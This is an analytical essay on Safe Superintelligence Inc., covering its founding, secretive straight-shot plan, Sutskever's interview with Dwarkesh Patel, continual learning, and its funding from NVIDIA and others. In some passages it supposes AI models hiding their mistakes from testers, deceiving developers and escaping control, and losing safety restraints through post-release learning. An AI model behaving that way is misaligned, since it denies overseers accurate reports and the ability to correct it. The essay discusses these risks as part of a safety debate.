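# Safe Superintelligence Inc.: its secretive straight-shot strategy and its effect on the AI race

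## What Safe Superintelligence is and why it was founded

Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) is an American artificial intelligence company with offices in Palo Alto and Tel Aviv. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist of OpenAI, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross, who had been an AI executive at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI. They set out to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, and to make it safe. The company planned to sell nothing before then, and it has told outsiders very little. SSI released no research results in its first two years, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Ilya新模型要来了？* ("Is Ilya's new model coming?", 2026). Investors have still put in a total of $8 billion, according to a figure from The Economist cited in Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*

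A lab with that much money, no products and few public results could ease the race to build advanced AI, because a company without customers has no launch to rush and can wait until its system is safe. It could also intensify the race, because rivals and governments who cannot see how far the lab has got may fear the worst and speed up. Both could happen at once, since the first effect depends on the pressures inside SSI and the second on what outsiders believe about it.

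### The terms of the question

People use "superintelligence" loosely. Singh applies it to AI that surpasses human abilities "across a broad range of tasks", a lower bar than surpassing them on nearly every task. SSI's founders don't define the term on their website. This matters more for SSI than it would for most companies because superintelligence is its only product, and nobody outside can say what would count as having finished it.

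Alignment is the problem of making an AI system act in line with human goals, values and intentions, even as its abilities grow. People can usually check the work of a system weaker than themselves, but they may be unable to detect errors or deception in the work of a superintelligence. Singh points out that testing can reveal a failure but cannot prove that no serious failure remains.

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models that are among the most capable of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are clear examples. It is harder to say whether SSI is one, because by late August 2026 it had published nothing that would let outsiders compare its work with theirs.

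Commercial racing means cutting time or care from development to win customers, revenue or investment before rivals do. The conditions for it were visible in November 2026, when *AI #195*, an issue of Zvi's weekly newsletter on AI, listed recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together on the day that Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public for the first time. The best new OpenAI model matched Anthropic's on one composite index of test results and trailed it by three points on another. Such close scores and quick releases show how little time a lab can spend on extra checks before it falls behind, though they do not prove that anyone skipped a safety check. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argued that competition between developers could make it harder to put safety first, according to Singh, citing WIRED.

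The last term, race perception, is what a lab or government believes about how close its rivals are, whether or not the belief is true. If the executives of a frontier lab became convinced that SSI was months away from superintelligence, they might halve the testing of their own next model, even if SSI had made no progress. A hidden lab could have this effect merely because outsiders think it capable of a surprise leap, a large gain in capability that they would learn of only after it had happened.

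### Sutskever and the break with OpenAI

Outsiders take that possibility seriously in SSI's case largely because Sutskever runs it. He earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. In 2012 he, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a neural network that labelled images accurately enough to transform computer vision. Hetzner (2024), in *Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI after mutinying against Sam Altman*, wrote that people commonly regard AlexNet as AI's Big Bang. Sutskever then worked at Google, co-founded OpenAI in December 2015, and as its chief scientist contributed to the GPT models that underlie ChatGPT. NVIDIA (2026), in a joint announcement with SSI, also credited him with leading the research behind OpenAI's reasoning models, which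 work through a problem at length before answering.

In 2023 Sutskever and Jan Leike took charge of a new OpenAI team called Superalignment. Its task was to work out within four years how to align systems more intelligent than people. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of its compute, the processing power used to train and run models.

Sutskever also sat on the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. On 17 November 2023 he and three independent directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, removed Sam Altman as chief executive. The board said publicly that Altman had not been consistently candid with it. Sutskever had given the board a long memo that accused Altman of lying. Greg Brockman, the board's chair, opposed the removal and resigned at once, and hundreds of employees threatened to follow.

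Sutskever changed sides within three days, posting on 20 November that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions and would do everything he could to reunite the company. He also joined the employees' call for the board to resign. Altman returned within a week. Sutskever left the board and, as Hetzner put it, seemingly vanished from the public eye until 14 May 2024, when he announced that he was leaving OpenAI for a project that was "very personally meaningful" to him. Leike also resigned and accused OpenAI of breaking its promise to give the safety team compute.

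SSI was probably, broadly speaking, a direct response to all this, but Sutskever's own words at the time do not establish it. In his farewell post he called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident that the company would build AI that was both safe and beneficial. It was other people who said he left because OpenAI had put money ahead of safety. Hinton told Bloomberg in June 2024 that those interested in safety, like Sutskever, wanted significant resources spent on it, and that those interested in profits, like Altman, did not. Hinton knows Sutskever well but, as his former teacher, is hardly neutral. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*, an Israeli news report of August 2026, also attributed the quarrel to ideology, saying that Sutskever favoured caution and Altman wanted to turn OpenAI into a profit-making company. Leike's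 complaint about compute is the strongest evidence, since he led the team in question, but it directly supports only an account of why Leike himself left, and Sutskever's reasons have to be inferred from it.

### The founding statement

On 19 June 2024, five weeks after his farewell post, Sutskever announced the new company and linked to its website. The three founders had written a single page of text, a little over 200 words long. It opens with the claim that "Superintelligence is within reach". The plan depends on that claim, because a company without income cannot wait indefinitely. The rest of the page consists of promises about how the company will work.

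The founders described SSI as the world's first "straight-shot" lab, with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". This means working towards superintelligence without releasing commercial products on the way. Sutskever told Bloomberg at the launch that the company would do nothing else until it had built a safe superintelligence. This is the easiest of the founders' promises for an outsider to check, because a product on sale is hard to hide. The record fits it so far. On 22 October 2026, Singh named a product from Thinking Machines Lab, another new research company led by a former OpenAI executive, but none from SSI. The main dispute about the plan is whether a lab should forgo what it could learn from public use.

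The founders wrote that they would treat safety and capabilities "in tandem", as technical problems that require engineering and scientific breakthroughs. They planned to "advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure our safety always remains ahead". SSI therefore did not set out to be a slow or cautious lab, although it made its speed conditional on safety.

The condition is hard to interpret because capability and safety are not measured on the same scale. It most naturally means that, before SSI builds a system of a given power, it will already know how to keep that system aligned. If so, the company would have to stop whenever its safety research fell behind. The founders did not say that they would stop, how they would measure the gap, or who besides themselves would judge it. Testing alone also could not show that safety was "always" ahead, because no amount of testing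 can rule out every serious failure.

The founders say two features of the company protect its work. Its single focus means "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles", and its business model means that safety, security and progress are "all insulated from short-term commercial pressures". The first is easy to understand, because a company without products has no release deadlines to meet.

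The founders never described the business model. Hetzner noted the day after the launch that they had not made clear how they would pay the bills or earn a return for investors, or whether they would cap investors' profits as OpenAI had done. OpenAI had begun with a similar promise, as a nonprofit that put a good outcome for everyone above its own interest. It later set up a profit-making arm, with capped returns, because it needed money for computing, "to pay the bills" in Altman's words. SSI has the same need for computing. The word "short-term" in SSI's promise also leaves room for long-term commercial pressure, since investors who put billions into a company expect to get more back eventually. Globes wrote in August 2026 that, by some estimates, some of SSI's investors were already pressing Sutskever to show progress towards a launch, but it did not say whose estimates these were.

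The founders wrote "This way, we can scale in peace" straight after promising to keep safety ahead. In AI, scaling means training larger models with more data and compute. "Peace" here seems to mean peace of mind, since a lab that is sure of its safety can enlarge its systems without dread. The next sentence, on product cycles and commercial pressure, suggests a second meaning, being left alone to work. 机器之心 gives a third interpretation, growing in quiet.

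That last sense describes how SSI has behaved, but the founders' page contains no commitment to secrecy and no argument for it. Two years later the chip maker NVIDIA said it had obtained "rare access" to SSI's "closely guarded research" before investing, so by then secrecy was a settled practice that SSI was content to have advertised. This difference matters when judging whether SSI's approach is calming or alarming, because a lab can turn down product deadlines and still publish its safety work or let outsiders examine its models. The promised refusal to sell might ease commercial racing, but most of the fear of a surprise leap would come from the secrecy, which the founding plan did not require.

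### From the launch to late 2026

The company has confirmed only part of its later history. In its July 2026 announcement with NVIDIA, it repeated the phrase about one goal and one product word for word, named Sutskever and Levy as its leaders, and said that new NVIDIA systems would raise its compute tenfold. The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab* added, citing the Wall Street Journal, that SSI had until then relied mainly on Google's chips. Neither company disclosed the size of the investment, so the available figures come from the press. Globes counts $7 billion in total, while Singh counts $8 billion. The difference may come from the earlier rounds, which The Decoder puts at about $2 billion. The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*, a Russian report that draws on The Information, puts them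 at more than $3 billion.

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June 2024 | Sutskever, Gross and Levy launch SSI | Founding statement |
| September 2024 | SSI raises $1 billion from Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia Capital, DST Global and SV Angel | Company announcement |
| March–April 2025 | SSI raises about $2 billion more, at a valuation of $30 billion or $32 billion | Press reports; The Decoder gives the lower valuation, The Insider the higher |
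| First half of 2025 | Meta tries to buy SSI; Sutskever refuses | Press reports |
| July 2025 | Gross leaves for Meta; Sutskever becomes chief executive | Press reports; NVIDIA confirms Sutskever's title |
| November 2025 | Sutskever tells the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is returning to an age of research | Interview, as 机器之心 summarises it |
| 27 July 2026 | NVIDIA announces a partnership with SSI and an investment in it | Joint statement; the reported sum of $5 billion comes from an unnamed source |
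| August 2026 | Gavin Baker, an investor in SSI, says that its first model is due within weeks | Investor's remark and rumour; Globes describes Sutskever as silent |
| 22 October 2026 | Latest known status: $8 billion raised in total, no product named | Press report by Singh |

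## The straight-shot plan, its critics and its revision

The founders promised a lab without products, but they never fully explained why such a lab would behave more safely than one with customers. Sutskever gave most of the explanation in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel on 25 November 2025. He also began to back away from the plan in that interview.

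### How the plan should reduce racing

Sutskever told Patel that companies in the market must take part in a "rat race" that "exposes you to difficult trade-offs". He probably had in mind choices like the one a company would face if it had promised customers a new model in March and its testers found in late February that the model sometimes hides its mistakes. The company could delay and lose sales to a rival, or launch on time and hope to repair the fault later. A lab that launches nothing avoids such choices, and the alternative Sutskever described was to do the research and "come out only when we are ready, and not before".

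This works only if launches are the main reason a lab hurries. A lab may also hurry to meet investors' deadlines or to keep up with a rival, and SSI may feel more pressure from a rival's progress than a company with customers would. A company that loses one round of releases can win its customers back with its next model, whereas SSI has only one product. If the first superintelligence took the whole market, and SSI learned that another lab was nearly there, SSI would have a strong reason to skip its final tests. The plan would then only have delayed the racing until the end of the project, when a mistake would do the most harm.

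Sutskever told Patel that several very powerful AIs would most likely appear at roughly the same time. He expected rivals to scramble to match the first one, as they have matched earlier advances, and companies then to specialise in different kinds of work. If he is right, a lab can survive coming second and has less reason to rush. Patel objected that the company with the first human-like learner could set copies of it to learn every job in the economy before anyone else had started. Sutskever granted that this was a valid argument but said his "strong intuition" was that things would go differently. He offered little else against it, so this part of the plan depends on a guess about how the market will behave.

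A lab without customers also saves staff and computing power. A company that sells access to a model needs chips to run it for users, engineers to keep it running and people to sell it, and some of its researchers end up working on product features. Sutskever pointed to these costs when he defended SSI's research budget against those of much larger rivals. A lab that put all of these savings into capabilities would race more efficiently, so the savings reduce racing only if the lab uses them for safety. SSI's founders promised to advance capabilities as fast as possible, and they have not said how they divide their people or chips between capabilities and safety.

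The last part of the argument, about test scores, is an inference, since the founding page does not mention them. Labs usually publish scores with each release, and their rivals then try to beat them, so a lab that publishes no scores gives its rivals nothing to beat. This eases the pressure on rivals only if they respond to what they can see rather than to what they fear the lab is doing in secret.

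Having no release to promote may also give a lab less reason to train its models for the tests. Sutskever told Patel that researchers who want a new model to look good at its release take ideas for training from the tests, probably without meaning to. He thought this could help explain why models with excellent scores still fail at ordinary work. He gave the example of a coding assistant that fixes one bug by introducing another and then, when the user complains, brings back the first. A lab with no release planned can still privately compare its models with the scores that others publish, however, so some of the temptation remains.

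### The case for releasing in stages

The main alternative is iterative deployment, which means releasing successively stronger models so that developers and society learn from each one. Patel described this as the explicit thinking of OpenAI and Anthropic, and argued for it to Sutskever.

Patel began with feedback from use. He could not think of another branch of engineering in which people had made the end product safer mostly by thinking about how to make it safe. Aeroplanes crash far less often per mile than they did decades ago, and bugs in Linux, a widely used operating system, are much harder to find. He argued that both improved mostly because people deployed them, noticed their failures and corrected them. Use also reveals faults that a general measure of ability can miss. In December 2026, for example, Zvi judged in *AI #197* that OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had the intelligence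 but had become less useful in many ways.

A defender of the straight shot can reply that the comparison with aeroplanes works only for failures that people survive. After a crash, investigators examine the wreck and engineers change the design. If a superintelligence deceived its developers and escaped their control, there might be nobody left who could fix it. Feedback from use is therefore least reliable for the most powerful systems. But that is also a reason to collect as much feedback as possible while systems are still weak, and SSI has collected none from users because it has released nothing.

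SSI can read about the failures of other labs' models, but how much that helps depends on how closely its own system resembles theirs. Sutskever said that SSI differs from other labs mainly in its technical approach, and the more unusual that approach is, the less other labs' failures reveal about it. The replies don't seem to answer this objection to the straight shot.

The argument from outside testing is weaker, because such testing does not require a public release. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, it limited a preview to "trusted partners". *AISN #77*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter, reported that the US government had asked for this limit so that the model's capabilities could be assessed first (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Zvi reported a newer arrangement in which OpenAI lets some outside testers, called embedded evaluators, work within the company.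 A lab that sells nothing could do the same, so this objection applies to SSI's secrecy and not to its refusal to sell.

The interview showed that a company working alone can miss an objection that an outsider raises within minutes. Sutskever suggested that companies should aim to build an AI that cares about all sentient life, partly because he expects the AI itself to be sentient and thinks this would be easier than building one that cares only about humans. Patel pointed out that most sentient beings would eventually be AIs, perhaps trillions of them, so an AI with this aim might not protect human control. Sutskever conceded that care for sentient life might not be the best criterion.

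People and governments also need time to adapt, and Sutskever largely agrees with his critics on this. He said that reading an essay about a powerful AI was nothing like watching one at work. He also predicted that, as AI becomes visibly more powerful, fierce competitors will start to cooperate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and AI companies will become "much more paranoid". The prediction about governments has some support. Besides the request over GPT-5.6, Hiscott and colleagues described an earlier American directive that had Anthropic restrict access to two of its models because of what they could do in cyberattacks. If Sutskever is right, a lab that hides its progress also withholds evidence that could make others more careful.

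SSI could answer that other companies already show the public plenty of powerful AI, so one more model would teach people little. This is a fair reply if SSI's system resembles the others, but if it is something new, as Sutskever hopes, years of using chatbots will have prepared people badly for it.

A lab that worked in private until the end would also leave everyone else very little time for a political decision about whether to hand control to a superintelligence. Zvi reports a growing recognition that, once a superintelligence exists, strong forces will push people to do so, and that the known alternatives look even worse. He says this applies even to a superintelligence that shares human aims, so SSI's success would not settle the question.

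Patel still worried about a sudden jump at the end. Sutskever replied that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan", including a straight shot, and that labs differ only over "the first thing that you get out of the door". He did not say what would be gradual. If SSI let in a hundred users, then a thousand, then a million, it would limit the early damage from a fault, but the first hundred would still be using a system far stronger than anything the public had used. Slow access does not replace iterative deployment, in which capability itself rises in steps, so that people have a chance to discover a type of fault in a system they can still outwit.

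Iterative deployment also has a serious drawback, because every release gives rivals something to beat. Sutskever expects the release of a human-like learner to have this effect even if nobody can see how it works, because it will show that "something different is possible". OpenAI acknowledged the pressure from rivals in *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of November 2026. It said that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September at "a real competitive cost", and that it made such decisions without knowing whether other labs kept comparable standards.

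OpenAI's remedy is for all labs to keep advancing in stages, but under the same rules. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, attributed the idea to Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, whom Sutskever had opposed in the boardroom in 2023. OpenAI has a stake in such rules because they would slow its rivals whenever it slows itself. Still, Sutskever had wished for something similar a year earlier, when he told Patel that it would help if the power of the strongest superintelligence "was somehow capped", although he was not sure how to do it.

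The straight shot has one solid advantage, freedom from launch dates. Its main weakness is that SSI may not discover how its unusual method fails until the system is very powerful. A lab could keep most of the advantage and reduce the weakness by giving independent testers private access to its models, but SSI has announced no such arrangement.

### What Sutskever changed in November 2025

When Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw a lot of merit in staying out of daily market competition, but he gave two reasons the company might change its plan.

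The one he called pragmatic was that the work might take a long time. He did not say why a long wait would favour an earlier release, but money is the obvious explanation. Later in the interview Patel asked when to expect a system that could learn as well as a human and then become superhuman, and Sutskever said "5 to 20" years, which means between late 2030 and late 2045. If SSI released nothing until the later date, it would have gone 21 years without a product. The founding page had described superintelligence as within reach, and five years fits that description much better than twenty. Sutskever's forecast therefore makes it quite possible that his condition for changing the plan will be met.

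He also expected the methods that other companies were using to "go some distance and then peter out", and said "we don't know how to build" the system he really wanted. SSI was testing its ideas about how people generalise so well from what they have learned to new situations. So in late 2025 the company was still searching for a method to carry out its straight-shot plan.

His other reason was that there is value in having the best AI out in the world, where people can see it. He presented this as a change of mind over the previous year: "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance." Even people who work on AI, he said, mostly cannot imagine what a much more powerful system would be like, and so "you've got to be showing the thing". He added, with an explicit hedge, that this change of mind might "back-propagate into the plans of our company". (Backpropagation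 is the procedure by which a neural network's errors lead to corrections in its earlier layers.)

This is a large concession, because critics of the straight shot had asked for AI to be deployed incrementally and in advance. But Sutskever named no model or date and did not say that SSI had decided anything, so it is not a new plan.

Sutskever also changed what the company would release. He says the term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, arose as a reaction to programs that could only play chess, and that pre-training, the first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, then encouraged the idea of a mind that can do every job once its training is over. He thinks this is the wrong goal. By that standard, he argues, humans are not AGIs either, since they start with a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, which they learn as they go.

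Sutskever instead imagines "a superintelligent 15-year-old that's very eager to go", which knows little and goes out to learn to be a programmer or a doctor. Patel described this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Deployment would therefore include a period of learning by trial and error, rather than "dropping the finished thing".

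This changes the argument about racing, because the project would continue after release. The system would need time in workplaces to become good at the work. SSI would need employers willing to take it on, chips to run the copies and staff to support them. Those employers would in effect be customers, and the company would have most of the distractions its founders wanted to avoid. Sutskever himself expected "a strong force to deploy them in the economy" unless regulation stopped it, and he expected faster growth in countries with friendlier rules.

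Patel pointed out that if many copies learn different jobs at the same time and then pool what they have learned, the result is a single model with all their skills, which no human workforce can match. Such a model could become superintelligent in practice without improving its own program. A large leap in ability could therefore come after release, and SSI's pre-release tests would have examined only the model as it was before it learned those jobs.

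### Continual learning and test-time training

Sutskever was describing continual learning, the ability of a model to keep acquiring lasting knowledge and skills after its release. Today's models mostly lack it. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in its network, and these normally stay fixed after training. Globes explained that when a user gives such a model a document, the model holds the text in a separate window that disappears when the conversation ends.

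Test-time training is one way to change this. It adjusts some of the model's weights during use, treating the material at hand as a small training set. The system learns something lasting only if it keeps these adjustments. Some versions of the method discard them when the task ends, so the adaptation is temporary.

In a toy example, a model with a single weight calculates the recommended dose of fertiliser for a flower bed. It multiplies the bed's area in square metres by the weight, which is 2, so the dose is 2 grams for 1 square metre and 8 grams for 4. A dose above 9 grams would poison a nearby pond, so before the release, testers confirm that the model never exceeds that limit for beds of up to 4 square metres.

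A gardener then gives it a manual that prescribes 3 grams for a bed of 1 square metre. A model with a fixed weight can repeat that figure during the conversation, but its weight remains 2 and the next user gets the old advice. A model with test-time training compares its own answer with the manual's, finds that it was 1 gram too low, and corrects its weight by part of the error:

new weight = old weight + step size × error × area = 2 + 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 2.5

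Learning from the manual has moved the model's recommendation for the small bed closer to the manual's figure. But the same weight also determines its recommendation for large beds, which is now 10 grams for a bed of 4 square metres. That is over the limit the testers checked. The manual did not mention large beds, and nobody tried to make the model unsafe.

Real models have billions of weights or more, so it is much harder to foresee what an adjustment will affect. A test before release covers only one set of weights. If the model keeps learning after that, people are soon using weights that were not tested, and copies with different employers become increasingly different. A malicious user could also deliberately teach a copy something harmful.

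Developers can partly address this by testing the learning process as well as the model. They can train the model on many kinds of material and examine how it changes, although they cannot test every sequence of experiences it might have after release. They can also allow only some weights to change, repeat the safety tests at regular intervals and restore an earlier version when a copy fails. But much of the safety work then takes place after release, while customers depend on the system. A company that finds a fault at that stage has to decide whether to switch off thousands of copies in use, a choice similar to deciding whether to delay a launch.

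OpenAI's proposed thresholds would have a similar problem. OpenAI wants to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, which it calls its closest approximation to a model's IQ. If a model kept learning, its perplexity at the end of training would soon be out of date.

Continual learning therefore fits poorly with a pure straight shot, in which a lab makes its system safe in private before releasing it. Even if the lab builds a safe learner, it cannot fully check beforehand what the system will become as it keeps learning. SSI could try to avoid the problem by letting the system learn only inside the company, but it would then lose all the feedback that Sutskever now says he values.

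A better learner might also be safer. Sutskever told Patel that alignment may be hard because a model's grasp of human values is fragile, and that this could be another instance of unreliable generalisation. The toy model generalised badly when it turned a fact about small beds into dangerous advice about large ones. A person who read the same manual would probably have remembered the pond. If SSI found out how to make machines generalise as people do, they might both learn faster and keep to their values more reliably. But Sutskever said that questions about what much better generalisation would do were "right now still unanswerable".

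SSI has not confirmed that it uses test-time training or has built any system capable of continual learning. Sutskever argued for continual learning in general terms, but when Patel asked how to make machines learn as people do, he said that circumstances made it hard to discuss in detail. In August 2026, amid rumours of a launch, Globes wrote that SSI's "apparent solution" was a model that can update its weights while it reads a document.

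Globes' Hebrew version of the story, *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* ("Investment from Nvidia and a launch date"), added that earlier attempts to teach models this way had led to uncontrolled loss of information or of safety restraints. Unnamed experts believed that SSI had solved this problem. The story also cited a skeptic, the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev, under a subheading that called continual learning a possible obstacle. No one quoted on either side had published a test of the system.

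### What SSI had released by December 2026

SSI appears to have released nothing as of 4 December 2026. FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, wrote that by 14 November SSI had released no model, product, paper or public demonstration of its research in the 29 months since its founding, and that the launch rumoured for August had not happened. FutureSearch's timeline places the Patel interview in July 2026, eight months too late, which makes the softer position appear to have accompanied the Nvidia deal. But its account of SSI's releases agrees with the other reports.

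SSI's lack of a product is ordinary for a company of its kind, and it is unusual mainly because it made having no products a principle. Singh, citing The Economist, reported that fewer than 35 per cent of 29 neolabs, which are new AI companies led by researchers, had released a commercial offering. Slightly more than half had published code, which SSI has not done.

That principle was back in SSI's public description of itself in July 2026, eight months after Sutskever had answered "Maybe". The joint announcement with NVIDIA again called the company the "world's first straight-shot SSI lab". The simplest explanation is that someone copied the company's standard description from its website, in which case the wording is weak evidence of what Sutskever intended by then. He may also have returned to the original plan because the new chips removed some of the pressure to earn money early. Or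 he may never have seen a conflict, since he had told Patel that even a straight shot would include a gradual release.

In the announcement, he said that SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". This suggests that the company had moved beyond small-scale tests, but his statement leaves open whether it would release the larger system to the public at an intermediate stage. FutureSearch took the deal as a sign that SSI would be building for a long time and would not launch anything soon.

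If SSI releases something before 2029, FutureSearch thinks the most likely first step is a research paper or public demonstration, at 29 per cent, with limited access to a hosted model next, at 24 per cent. These are one forecaster's estimates, and they are too close together to favour either strongly. A paper on safety would fit the founding plan, but paid access to a model short of superintelligence would end the straight shot as the founders described it.

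## Money and researchers without a product

SSI has no customers, so its investors pay for its staff and computing. Much of what outsiders know about this funding comes from unnamed sources. SSI itself announced the $1 billion it raised in September 2024, but the $5 billion valuation comes from press reports such as Nolan (2025), *OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever’s new AI startup*. A valuation is the price of the whole company, based on what investors just paid for part of it. If the $5 billion includes the new money, $1 billion buys a fifth of the shares.

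SSI's valuation rose quickly. In February 2025 Bloomberg's source said that Greenoaks Capital Partners, a San Francisco venture capital firm, planned to put $500 million into a new round that valued SSI at over $30 billion. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, puts that round at about $2 billion and the valuation at $30 billion, six times the September figure. Reuters' *Alphabet, Nvidia invest in OpenAI co-founder Sutskever's SSI, source says*, from April 2025, gives a valuation of $32 billion and reports, based on one source, that NVIDIA and Google's parent company, Alphabet, had bought stakes.

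NVIDIA invested again in July 2026 and this time announced it publicly, calling the investment "substantial" without giving a figure. According to eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026), Bloomberg reported the amount as $5 billion, while TechCrunch's source would say only that it was multiple billions.

| Date | Sum | Valuation | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
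| September 2024 | $1 billion | $5 billion | SSI announced the sum; Nolan reports the valuation |
| March–April 2025 | About $2 billion | $30 billion or $32 billion | Unnamed sources; JNS has the lower valuation, Reuters the higher |
| April 2025 | Unknown sums from Alphabet and NVIDIA, perhaps part of the same round | Not stated separately | One unnamed source of Reuters; all three companies declined to comment |
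| 27 July 2026 | Reportedly $5 billion from NVIDIA | None disclosed | The companies confirm an investment; press reports supply the sum, as eWeek explains |

These sums add up to The Economist's total of $8 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026) attributes the lower total of "more than $7 billion" to PitchBook, a firm that collects data on private companies. PitchBook may have used a smaller estimate of NVIDIA's payment or left out part of an earlier round.

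Nobody seems to have reported a valuation for the July 2026 deal, and FutureSearch found that neither company had disclosed one. The last known figure is $32 billion, from April 2025. News reports still present it as current, but it is probably wrong by now. Outsiders therefore do not know how much of SSI is owned by NVIDIA, its main chip supplier. If NVIDIA paid $5 billion at the old price per share, SSI was worth $37 billion after the deal, including the new cash, and NVIDIA's new shares made up 13.5 per cent of the company. If SSI was worth $100 billion after the deal, the same $5 billion bought only 5 per cent.

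### How investors price a company with no revenue

Investors usually price a young company by its sales and how fast they grow. SSI has none, and The Information remarked in 2025 that its backers must be considering more than projections of revenue that did not exist. They may be treating the company as a bet with a small chance of an enormous prize. The simplest version of the calculation is:

value today = chance of success × value if successful

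If a successful SSI would be worth $3 trillion, a price of $32 billion implies about a 1 per cent chance of success (32 ÷ 3,000 = 0.0107). The $3 trillion is only an assumption. For comparison, OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion in November 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). If a successful SSI were worth that much, the same price would imply a 2.6 per cent chance.

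This version leaves out dilution and waiting. SSI will probably have to sell more shares to pay for computing, and each sale shrinks the fraction that earlier investors own. They also want a return for the years in which they could have put the money elsewhere. With both included, the formula becomes:

value today = chance × value if successful × fraction kept ÷ (1 + yearly return)^years

Sutskever forecast that a system able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away. For an investor who wants a return of 10 per cent a year and expects later funding rounds to halve their stake, the $32 billion valuation implies about a 3 per cent chance of success if the wait is 5 years and about 14 per cent if it is 20. If the investor wants 20 per cent a year, the implied chance for the 20-year wait rises to 82 per cent, which nobody could reasonably believe about an unproven laboratory. One can therefore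 infer little about the odds from the price without knowing how long investors expect to wait, though the price does suggest that they are hoping for the early end of Sutskever's range.

SSI could also be sold, and that possibility makes it worth more even if it never builds a superintelligence. Radical Ventures, an investment firm that backs many AI labs, treats a sale of a lab's people and ideas to a larger company as the base case for a neolab. Venture investors usually hold preferred shares, which give them first claim on the proceeds of a sale, so a headline valuation can overstate what the whole company would sell for. SSI has not published the terms of its shares or said whether investors' profits are capped.

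A government might also stop a private company from keeping $3 trillion from the most powerful technology in the world. And the calculation includes only the investors' gains and losses. If a superintelligence went badly wrong, they could lose no more than they had put in, while everyone else might lose far more. News that made the project more dangerous could therefore raise SSI's valuation if it also made success more likely.

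FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* argues that if AI systems soon automate AI research, OpenAI or Anthropic will reach superintelligence first, so anyone who puts billions into a neolab must expect today's methods to stall. Sutskever does expect that, and his backers may agree. But NVIDIA has backed OpenAI as well as SSI, and Google has put billions into Anthropic while its parent, Alphabet, reportedly owns part of SSI. For investors like these, a small stake in a lab with an unusual method is a hedge that can be worth buying even if they think a stall is unlikely.

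### What NVIDIA and Alphabet gain

Both companies sell SSI computing power, its greatest need. In the week of Reuters' report, Google's cloud division announced a deal to supply SSI with tensor processing units (TPUs), AI chips that Google designed and originally kept for its own use. Developers have mostly preferred NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), which had more than 80 per cent of the market, but two sources told Reuters that SSI was mainly using TPUs. As a well-known customer, SSI could help Google show others that serious research was possible without NVIDIA's hardware.

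NVIDIA's investment in 2026 partly won that customer back. The Decoder saw the deal as a way to fend off Google as a rival supplier. SSI also agreed to work with NVIDIA on NVIDIA's current and future computing platforms. Its advice might be useful because a lab with an unusual method may need chips to do things that other customers have not yet asked for.

Semafor described the investment as NVIDIA "paying for a customer", since much of the $5 billion would come back as orders for GPUs. Axios' *Nvidia reignites "circular" financing concerns as it weighs OpenAI deal* (2026) put NVIDIA's profit margin at 75 per cent. If SSI spent all $5 billion on NVIDIA's products at that margin, NVIDIA would make a $3.75 billion profit, and its shares in SSI would in effect have cost it $1.25 billion. The actual cost is higher, because SSI will spend some of the money on other things, and because advanced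 chips are scarce enough that NVIDIA could probably have sold many of them to other buyers without investing.

Critics worry that such circular deals make suppliers and customers fail together. SSI adds little to that risk compared with OpenAI. In the same week, NVIDIA was reportedly considering a $250 billion guarantee for an OpenAI data centre. Semafor thought the bet on SSI was fairly safe even if the lab never earned anything, because others would want to use its computer. SpaceXAI and Meta had already leased out spare capacity on supercomputers they built.

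These investors can profit without a product launch, which matters for the AI race. A venture fund makes money only if SSI becomes more valuable, whereas NVIDIA also makes money whenever SSI buys its chips. NVIDIA is therefore probably more patient than a fund about products, but it also has a strong reason to want SSI to run larger experiments.

### Ten times the compute in twelve months

SSI said that NVIDIA's money would "let us 10x our compute in the next 12 months", which means by about July 2027, in a post quoted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). SSI did not say how much compute it started with, so readers cannot work out from the multiple alone how much it will have.

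FutureSearch estimates that by the end of 2028 SSI will have enough computing hardware to draw 0.29 gigawatts of electricity, with a range of 0.06 to 1.09. OpenAI's Stargate project is heading towards about ten gigawatts. SSI would be small compared with that, but far larger than a group testing ideas on a few racks of chips.

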